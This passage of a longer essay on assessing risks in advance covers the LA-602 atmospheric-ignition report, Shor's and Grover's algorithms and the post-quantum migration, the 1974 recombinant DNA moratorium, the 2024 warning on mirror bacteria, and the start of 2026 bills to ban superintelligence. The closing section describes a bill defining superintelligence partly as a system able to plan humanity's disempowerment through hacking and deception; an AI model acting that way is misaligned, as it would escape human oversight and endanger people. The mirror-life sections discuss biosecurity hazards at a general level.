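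They called the ratio L(T)/G(T) the safety factor and found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a forum post that works through the report, gives values in the thousands at lower temperatures and a minimum of 1.6 at about 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. A 60% margin would be uncomfortably thin if a bomb could reach that temperature, but the report gives a separate reason to think that none could.

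That reason concerns the volume of air a bomb would have to heat. The particles that carry the energy of fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a much smaller fireball without heating it. A sphere of air with that radius contains about 3 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus would carry 15 MeV on average, for a total of nearly 5 × 10³² MeV. Splitting a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so a bomb would have to split about a million kilograms even if all its energy went into those nuclei. The first bomb split little more than one kilogram, and at most about 1% of its energy was available to heat the air this way, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

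### What the physicists knew before the first test

LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico, so it cannot show by itself what the physicists knew when they went ahead. Bethe said he had done his own calculation in 1942 and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, had meanwhile gone to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke report that, by Compton's account, the two men concluded they needed experiments to rule out the danger.

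Nobody did those experiments before Trinity. Konopinski did more thorough calculations at Los Alamos, and he and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943 that has never been published. The project's official historian, David Hawkins, recorded in 1947 that the calculations had shown losses exceeding gains by "a reasonable factor" at any temperature. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes his account.

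The physicists therefore had a good theoretical argument before the test but no direct measurements of the reaction. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller had a motive to say this, since he was promoting the hydrogen bomb, but his remark fits the record better than Bethe's recollection 46 years later that he had been completely certain.

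The famous odds come from a much weaker source, a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, so the number changed in retelling. An article in Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of his supposed remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

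No known calculation from the time gives a probability. LA-602 compares two rates, and Bethe objected in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities". Fermi took bets before Trinity on whether the air would catch fire, but Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. The story still circulates as an example of recklessness. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, cited it when he warned that an arms race with China could lead AI developers to take excessive risks. The record is less dramatic than the story. The group took the question seriously and answered it with theory, then tested the bomb before anyone had checked the theory for nitrogen.

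Oak Ridge National Laboratory made that check in the early 1950s, when it built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the government wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the real margin of safety was wider. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain. The largest bomb ever exploded had a yield of about 50 megatons.

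### What a quantum computer would break

The bomb's designers needed to determine only once whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the answer was a simple yes or no. Research on quantum computers gave defenders a more detailed answer by showing which codes they had to replace and which they could keep.

Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secrets over a line that others can read. In RSA, the best-known system, the receiver publishes a number N, the product of two large secret primes. Anybody can use N to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can easily decrypt it. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover them from N in a practical amount of time.

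In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, found a way for a quantum computer to do it. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Choose a number a that shares no factor with N, and divide a, a², a³ and so on by N. The remainders eventually repeat after some number of steps, r. If r is even, N divides the product

(a^(r/2) − 1) × (a^(r/2) + 1)

and each bracket will usually share one of the secret primes with N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so r is 4. The brackets are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with it is 5.

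For a number with 617 digits, the pattern is far too long to write out. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can calculate the remainders for a vast number of exponents in one combined state. Reading that state directly would give only one of them at random. Shor realized that a further operation, the quantum Fourier transform, would make most of the possible readings cancel out and leave those that reveal r. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits, so longer keys offer little protection.

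A variant of Shor's algorithm solves the discrete logarithm problem, on which Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve cryptography depend. Shor had therefore shown that a large quantum computer would break almost all the public-key encryption and digital signatures then in use. His result, like exploratory engineering, gave a lower bound on what an unbuilt machine could do.

### What it would not break

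Shor's result does not apply to symmetric ciphers such as AES, in which both sides hold the same secret key, because these ciphers have no known pattern of the kind he exploited. An attacker without a better method has to try the keys one after another, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

Lov Grover, also at Bell Labs, published a faster quantum search in 1996. A quantum state gives every possible key an amplitude, and the chance of reading a key is the square of its amplitude. With M keys, each amplitude starts at 1/√M. Each round of Grover's algorithm adds about 2/√M to the amplitude of the right key, so after somewhat fewer than √M rounds a reading will almost certainly produce it. For a 128-bit key, M is 2¹²⁸ and √M is 2⁶⁴, which is why people say the algorithm halves a key's effective length.

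Defenders also needed to know whether somebody would later find an even faster search. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm, including any not yet discovered, can be faster by more than a constant factor if the attacker can only test keys. This is because each test can shift only a little amplitude towards the right key.

Doubling the key to 256 bits therefore restores the original 128 bits of protection, and AES already had a 256-bit version. Even the 128-bit key is safer than 64 bits of protection would normally be, because the rounds of Grover's algorithm must run one after another. At a million rounds a second, 2⁶⁴ rounds would take more than 500,000 years, and a million machines sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner. But the theorem doesn't cover attacks that exploit a weakness in the cipher itself.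 Confidence that AES can resist those attacks comes from decades of failed attempts to break it.

### From the call for proposals to the deadlines

Replacing public-key encryption was harder because it required mathematical problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers could solve. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals. It received 82 by the deadline a year later and accepted 69 as complete, and cryptographers around the world then tried to break them.

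NIST chose four winners in July 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA provide digital signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly and, like AES, lose little security to quantum attacks. In March 2025 NIST added HQC, a backup for ML-KEM based on different mathematics, and expected to finish that standard in 2027.

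Governments have set deadlines for the change. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbid RSA and elliptic-curve codes in federal systems after 2035. The US National Security Agency wants new equipment for national security systems to support the new algorithms from January 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The European Union wants every member state to start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Some companies moved sooner, and by late 2025 more than half of the human-generated web traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare used the new key agreement.

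These dates depend on guesses about when somebody will build a large enough machine, and estimates of the size needed have kept falling. Qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into one reliable one. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking a key of about this size would take roughly a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the figure to 20 million in 2019, running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney reduced it to under a million, running for less than a week. In February 2026 the start-up Iceberg Quantum claimed that fewer than 100,000 would be enough, though its design needs connections between distant qubits that are difficult to build.

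The estimates fell by a factor of about 10,000 in fourteen years, mainly because researchers found better algorithms and error correction. Gidney made the same assumptions about hardware in 2025 as in 2019. Each estimate gives the number of qubits that would be enough for one method that should work, and a better method can always lower that number. Nobody has proved a useful minimum. A government that had planned around a billion qubits would have felt safer than it was. Google responded to the recent progress by setting a 2029 deadline for its own move, six years before most of the official deadlines.

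Shor's algorithm probably also brought the quantum computer closer. Quantum computing was a small theoretical specialty before 1994, and the prospect of reading other countries' messages gave intelligence agencies a strong reason to fund it. Opponents of advance study worry about this kind of acceleration. But defenders had an advantage in this case because the replacements for RSA, unlike Drexler's shields, do not depend on the new technology. Defenders could install them on ordinary computers while attackers were still waiting for a quantum computer.

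### Recorded messages and a broken replacement

That advantage does not protect messages people have already sent. An intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once it has a quantum computer, even if the code has changed by then. If a medical record has to stay secret for twenty years and the machine arrives in 2040, any recorded copy sent with RSA after 2020 is exposed too early. The new standards appeared only in 2024. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the deception.

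The replacements can fail too. SIKE, a candidate based on maps between elliptic curves, attracted interest because its keys were unusually small. NIST kept it for a further round of study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before cryptographers proposed the method behind SIKE. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

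Both breaks came before NIST had standardised either system, so the competition worked as intended. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve code, so an attacker would have had to break both. Many current systems combine ML-KEM with an older code for the same reason.

Nobody had proved that SIKE was hard to break, and its supporters relied on about a decade of failed attempts to do so. ML-KEM also rests on unproved assumptions, although more people have studied the lattice problems behind it, and for longer. Advance study allowed defenders to be very confident about which codes to abandon, but much less certain about what to adopt.

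### When a bound can be trusted

A trustworthy bound has to cover every route to the harm. The limit on quantum search does this for attackers who only test keys, because its proof applies to every algorithm they could use. LA-602 came close. It examined the fusion of nitrogen in detail and dismissed several other reactions, but it left a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and called for more work.

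The theory must also have passed tests under the conditions where people apply it. Bethe (1946) defended the atmospheric calculation on this ground, noting that nuclei in the heated air would have less energy than those physicists routinely studied in laboratories, and that experiments on light nuclei had confirmed the theory at low energies. The 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test shows what can happen otherwise. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about six megatons, partly because they treated one form of lithium in the fuel as almost inert, an error that more careful arithmetic could not have corrected. Fast neutrons turned that lithium into more fuel, the yield reached 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

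Where a quantity is uncertain, the calculation should use the most dangerous plausible value and still leave a wide margin, as LA-602 did for the fusion rate. The margin applies only to the device analysed, which is why Bethe wanted a new study before any test of an improved bomb.

People with no stake in the result should be able to challenge it. Cryptographers could attack SIKE because its design was public, but LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s and was written mainly by people who worked for the project whose safety they were judging. Separate evidence can partly make up for such secrecy. Bethe pointed out that the elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, which are much hotter than the air around a bomb and do not explode from these reactions. He called this evidence supplementary because estimates of the temperatures inside stars also depend on theory.

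Finally, the remaining chance of error has to be small compared with the harm. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made this point about particle colliders, which some people feared might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into similar matter. One group had put the chance of this below 2 in 100 million. With a population of six billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, which few people would accept from a physics experiment. Compton's supposed threshold of three in a million would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945.

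A risk estimate should include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010. Suppose a calculation shows that ignition is impossible, but there is one chance in 10,000 that it contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of ignition if it does. The total risk is then one in a million, not zero. A second, equally reliable argument would reduce the risk to one in 10 billion, but only if mistakes in the two arguments were independent. Bethe's two arguments were not fully independent, since he used the same theory of nuclear reactions for bombs and for stars.

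## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: two halts called by biologists

In 1974, molecular biologists had just learned to move genes between species. Nobody knew whether the results could be dangerous, so some of the leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone part of the work until they knew more. The designers of the atomic bomb, by contrast, had tested it before anyone measured how readily nitrogen fuses. Fifty years after the 1974 request, another group of biologists studied the dangers of mirror life, organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to ours, and then called for a lasting halt to research that could create it.

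### Joining genes from different species

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Some enzymes cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, leaving loose ends that stick to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. A second enzyme seals the join. A biologist can use these enzymes to add a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and then mix the plasmid with *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. A few of the bacteria take up the plasmid. As they multiply, they copy the gene, and if it works in its new host, they also make the protein it encodes.

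In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that escaped bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg postponed the experiment. But by 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had developed a method for putting foreign DNA into bacteria that almost any laboratory could use. After Boyer described it at a conference that June, the participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg.

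Berg's committee published a letter in July 1974. Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The signatories admitted that they were judging a potential risk from few data. They wanted a moratorium in the strict sense, a halt that would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

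### Asilomar and the tests that followed

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the halted recombinant DNA experiments. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers reminded the scientists that anyone injured by an experiment could sue them. The next day most participants agreed to resume nearly all the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they guessed were more dangerous. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

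The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria that were unlikely to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The middle grade required that no more than one in 100 million be able to do so. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama built a strain for this purpose that needed nutrients missing from the human gut and died in bile.

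A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria. Even at a survival rate of one in 100 million, roughly 10,000 could survive if the whole litre escaped. The riskier experiments therefore needed both physical and biological containment.

Some local governments wanted stricter limits. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents studied it. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo recalls that some states and towns regulated or banned such research before the federal government did.

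Meanwhile, researchers tried to measure the danger. In 1975 British volunteers swallowed *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, and it disappeared from their guts within days. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe led a more direct test with polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses. Their team put polyoma DNA into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, but the mice did not become infected. Bacterial viruses carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect some mice after injection, though far less readily than polyoma itself, and critics said this showed a new route of infection. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so an animal gene copied straight from a chromosome would seldom work in *E. coli*.

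The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to bacteria from those laboratories. The tests covered only a few combinations of genes in one weak strain, so they could not prove every experiment safe, but they made the original fear much less plausible.

### Why the moratorium held, and why it ended

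As far as anyone knows, every laboratory respected the halt. The scientists who called it had invented the methods and were giving up their own experiments. Most other researchers depended on a few public funders, who could punish a breach. The halt covered only part of the field, and little was lost by waiting because no company yet had a product to sell and no army had asked for one.

The recombinant DNA halt was also short, since scientists had to hold back for only the seven months between the letter and the Asilomar meeting. Suppose thirty laboratories could do the forbidden experiments, and each had a 1% chance of breaking the halt in any year. The chance that all of them would comply is about 84% over seven months, but about one in 8,500 over thirty years.

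Competition grew once the work resumed. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several teams raced to make insulin in bacteria. In early 1977 one team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. Congress considered laws to control the research that year, and many biologists lobbied against them. American regulators approved human insulin from bacteria in 1982. By then a permanent ban would have had to overcome an industry as well as curious scientists, although an agreement on how to work safely had ended the moratorium.

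### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Living things mostly use only one form. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. Handedness matters because molecules work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala compares this to the way a left glove will not fit a right hand. People cannot digest left-handed glucose, for example, although The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says they can taste it.

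A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Its parts would still fit one another, so with suitable food it should grow as well as its natural counterpart. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once.

The danger would come from contact between mirror organisms and ordinary life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* paper that raised the alarm, describes how an immune system could fail against a mirror organism. Immune cells detect microbes partly by the shape of the microbes' surface molecules. To build a lasting defence, they also cut foreign proteins into fragments and display the fragments to other cells. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

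Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system kills them. If it failed to kill mirror bacteria, their growth could be fatal even without toxins or any special means of attack. A single bacterium that doubled once a day unchecked would have a trillion descendants after 40 days, weighing about a gram in total.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, because they could not use a mirror cell's machinery. Amoebae and other predators might be unable to digest mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore compare them to an invasive species with few enemies, and say they could spread between ecosystems and infect many kinds of plants and animals.

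Food would be the mirror bacterium's main weakness, because most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can grow on those alone. An engineer could also add the ability to use natural glucose. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records a discussion chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser. The British experts there thought photosynthetic mirror life might be the most serious threat, since it would not need to find food.

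### How far away it is

Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA thousands of bases long. The smallest genome anyone has built for a free-living bacterium has about 531,000 base pairs. The team that made it in 2016 put it into an existing cell, but there is no mirror cell to receive a mirror genome.

One route to a mirror bacterium would be to learn how to build an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, then do the same with mirror parts. Another would be to convert an ordinary bacterium in stages. Nobody can do either yet, but researchers have good reasons to try building simple, ordinary cells from scratch, because doing so would teach them how life works.

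Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author of the warning, said in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that it was probably quite some way off, and the article gives a range of 10 to 50 years. The British group thought it was at least decades away but could not rule out a breakthrough.

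### The warning of December 2024

*Science* published the paper on 12 December 2024. Its 38 authors include immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists. Many of them also wrote the accompanying *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, which is almost 300 pages long. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the report's authors include two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

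Several of the scientists who issued the warning had wanted to make mirror life themselves. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass write that they began working on a mirror cell around 2018, and that they do not call for bans often or lightly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a team millions of dollars to design and build mirror cells. As in 1974, the warning deserves extra weight because it comes from people who are giving up their own project and lose something if others believe them.

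Their conclusion was much firmer than their evidence about any particular outcome. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and they had become "deeply concerned" that widespread harm was plausible. They gave no probability, and Michael Kay, a co-author, said in a statement reproduced in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. Asimov Press found the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times in the technical report.

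They nevertheless recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. In their view, regulators should forbid research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and funders should not pay for it. Regulators should also prevent anyone from making a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and consider monitoring sales of the chemical units of mirror DNA. They wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue.

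Adamala and colleagues rejected engineered safeguards, the approach that had ended the recombinant DNA moratorium, because once a contained mirror bacterium existed, someone could fairly easily remove its safeguards or copy the method without them. A designer could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that nature does not supply, as Curtiss had done with his strain, and could add several such safeguards. If two safeguards each failed in one cell in 100 million, and the failures were independent, both would fail in only one cell in ten million billion. This calculation does not account for deliberate removal, which would make all the safeguards fail together.

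### Reviews and funding decisions in 2025 and 2026

The authors helped to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise further discussion. In 2025 participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that several American funders said they would not support attempts to make mirror life. Britain's main public funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

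At the fund's request, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. Two speakers, Philip Dawson and Romy Chakraborty, said that mirror molecules on their own offered significant benefits and few risks. Karl Thompson said that views on the threat from mirror cells varied and much of the evidence needed to assess it was missing. James Smith of the fund wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk.

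The World Health Organization agreed with the biologists on most points. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. WHO also expects that people could not protect every threatened species, even if they developed treatments for themselves.

The US Government issued a stronger measure in July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways and could seriously harm society, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). It does not forbid purely computational work unless that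 work involves countries or organisations of concern, and stopping privately funded research would need a new law.

Scientists and regulators met again at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. No international agreement yet bans creating mirror life, though BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be actively trying.

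### Is the danger overstated?

Some scientists doubt that a mirror bacterium would do well outside a laboratory. The experts in the British discussion noted that the wrong handedness might hide it from the immune system but also stop it from invading cells, and nobody knows which effect would matter more. Ireland mentions that the sugars on cell surfaces, which immune systems use to recognise invaders, vary in handedness between species, so a mirror microbe might be easier to detect than the warning suggests. At the American workshop, Lynn Rothschild raised survivorship bias, since biologists study organisms that succeeded and the fossil record is full of others that did not.

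The authors have a reasonable answer to the objection about invading cells, because a bacterium can grow in blood or between cells if nothing clears it away. Their answer on survival in the wild is weaker. Mirror bacteria could grow somewhere on food that has no handedness, but that doesn't show they could compete with natural microbes that eat almost everything. Vaughn Cooper and other participants wanted to know what predation on mirror bacteria would look like, and no experiment has shown this.

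Experts also disagree about treatment. The British group thought some existing antibiotics could clear an infection. WHO expected only a few to work, and early computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest the same. But medicine for patients would not protect forests or oceans. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria but, in a passage quoted by Micah Hanks, sees "little realistic prospect" of averting the large and irreversible harms that way.

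The case for not building mirror bacteria can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. A 1% chance that creating them would kill a quarter of humanity amounts to about 20 million expected deaths. Max More rejected a similar argument when Bill Joy called for giving up whole technologies, because he thought such restraint would do harm and was bound to fail. Giving up mirror bacteria would do much less harm if other methods can supply the useful molecules.

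### Drugs, factories and the mirror ribosome

Mirror molecules are useful for the same reason that mirror bacteria might be dangerous. The body breaks them down slowly and may not mount an immune reaction to them, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Mirror DNA could also store data for a long time. The British group warned that a ban on all "mirror life" research could end this work, because people sometimes use the term for single molecules too.

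The authors had tried to avoid that by restricting only mirror organisms and the largest components. Charo explained that the wording matters because some bans on human cloning in the 1990s defined cloning so badly that they also covered laboratory work unrelated to making babies. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA that anyone may make, which would leave short strands available for medicine but could obstruct research on data storage.

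It is harder to settle whether mirror bacteria are needed for production. Chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in large amounts, and the British group considered this a key motive for wanting mirror bacteria, which could produce them. Adamala and colleagues, like WHO, reply that other methods should be enough. That is probably right for small drugs but less certain for large proteins.

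A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that links amino acids into proteins, might solve the problem without a living cell. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating mirror life. At the American workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that making one might be a red line, since researchers could use it in a mixture that copies its own parts and then enclose the mixture in a membrane. Others thought large technical hurdles would remain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it for manufacturing if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce, because once the ribosome was in common use, many laboratories would be only a few steps from putting it into a cell.

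### Publishing a danger

A would-be attacker can learn what to build from a detailed warning. Nick Bostrom calls a risk from spreading true information an information hazard. A recipe can obviously create one, but so can drawing attention to a possibility. In a 1999 memo that journalists found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

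Biologists had faced the problem in 2011, when two laboratories produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked an advisory board whether journals should publish the results. Michael Imperiale, a former board member, recalled at the workshop that the board first recommended publishing the finding but giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. It later recommended publishing both papers in revised form. The first recommendation was meant to warn people about the viruses without explaining how to make them, which is hard to do when scientists want to check the evidence.

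Nobody has a complete recipe for mirror life that could be kept secret. The case for publishing the warning is that scientists, funders and governments have a decade or more to act, but only if they know about the danger. Keeping quiet was also risky, because the people most likely to create mirror life were well-meaning scientists. A group had warned briefly in *Science* as early as 1992 that mirror organisms might be immune to attack by natural life, but few people remembered the warning, and public funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported work towards creating them.

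Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on who would otherwise create mirror bacteria. Suppose that, without a warning, well-meaning researchers have a 20% chance of creating them over thirty years and malicious ones have a 1% chance. If a warning cuts the well-meaning researchers' chance to 5% but triples the malicious ones' to 3%, the chance that somebody creates the bacteria falls from about 21% to 8%. The warning would be harmful if no well-meaning scientist had been interested, since it would only triple the malicious risk. It could also be harmful if attackers, who would release the bacteria on purpose, were much more dangerous than careless researchers.

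The danger increases as the studies become more detailed. Regulators want to know which experiments would bring mirror life closest, but a ranked list would also help someone planning to make it. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* describes a project to assess the technical steps while trying to minimise information hazards. RAND researchers also argue, in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that secrecy is impractical because the skills and materials are spread around the world. They fear that secrecy would also make rival governments suspicious, and they want the United States to begin by working openly with China and other scientific powers. Their fear is reasonable, since Soviet biologists assumed that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a lie.

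### What would end the halt on mirror life?

The biologists of 1974 could test the danger they feared with a limited experiment. They put virus genes into weakened bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice in a secure laboratory, and used the results to relax the rules. Biologists cannot do the same for mirror bacteria, because the decisive test would require making one, which is what those calling for a halt want to prevent. The British experts accepted that people would not understand many of the risks unless someone created mirror life.

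Researchers can still test parts of the argument. Fady wants laboratories to check whether immune systems detect mirror molecules, a test that would not require a mirror cell. The authors suggested doing similar studies in open international programmes, in case prevention fails.

Such results could more easily change a sceptic's mind than justify building the organism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic. A test then finds a strong immune reaction to their components, which has an 80% chance of occurring if the bacteria are harmless and a 20% chance if they are not. That person should lower their estimate to about 10%, which is still far too high for an organism with few benefits.

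Charo has criticised halts that lack a clear way out. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on editing human genes recommended waiting for a "societal consensus" that they did not define, which she saw as a veiled call for prohibition. The phrase "compelling evidence" is open to the same criticism, since "Confronting risks of mirror life", the *Science* paper, does not specify what evidence would be enough. Its proposal is therefore closer to indefinite prevention than to a moratorium, even though it invites people to prove it wrong. But a clear exit is less useful for mirror life than it was for recombinant DNA in 1975, because a premature decision to resume might be impossible to reverse.

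The halt on mirror life also has to last much longer. At present, creating it would be too large and expensive a project for one determined researcher, unlike editing human embryos, which the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did in 2018 despite wide opposition. But ordinary research on synthetic cells and mirror molecules will continue and will make mirror life easier to create. If the cost began at $500 million and halved every five years, it would be about $31 million after twenty years, which many universities and companies could afford. Adamala and colleagues want governments to keep several difficult and expensive steps in the way of anyone who tries, and to review the rules regularly as new methods emerge.

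## Bills and draft treaties to ban superintelligence

Biologists could halt work on mirror life partly because hardly anyone was trying to make it and nobody was making money from it. Several of the world's richest companies say they aim to build superintelligence, so its opponents have gone to legislatures instead. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills to ban it. Researchers and campaigners outside government had already drafted an international agreement and collected signatures for a ban. None of these proposals has become law, and they differ widely in what they would forbid.

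### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system would count as superintelligence if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test could cover a system that was poor at most human work but extremely good at hacking, deception and designing diseases.

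The bill would also restrict some systems that have dangerous abilities but fall short of superintelligence. In a statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar mentions the ability to develop biochemical weapons and to develop new AI in place of human researchers.

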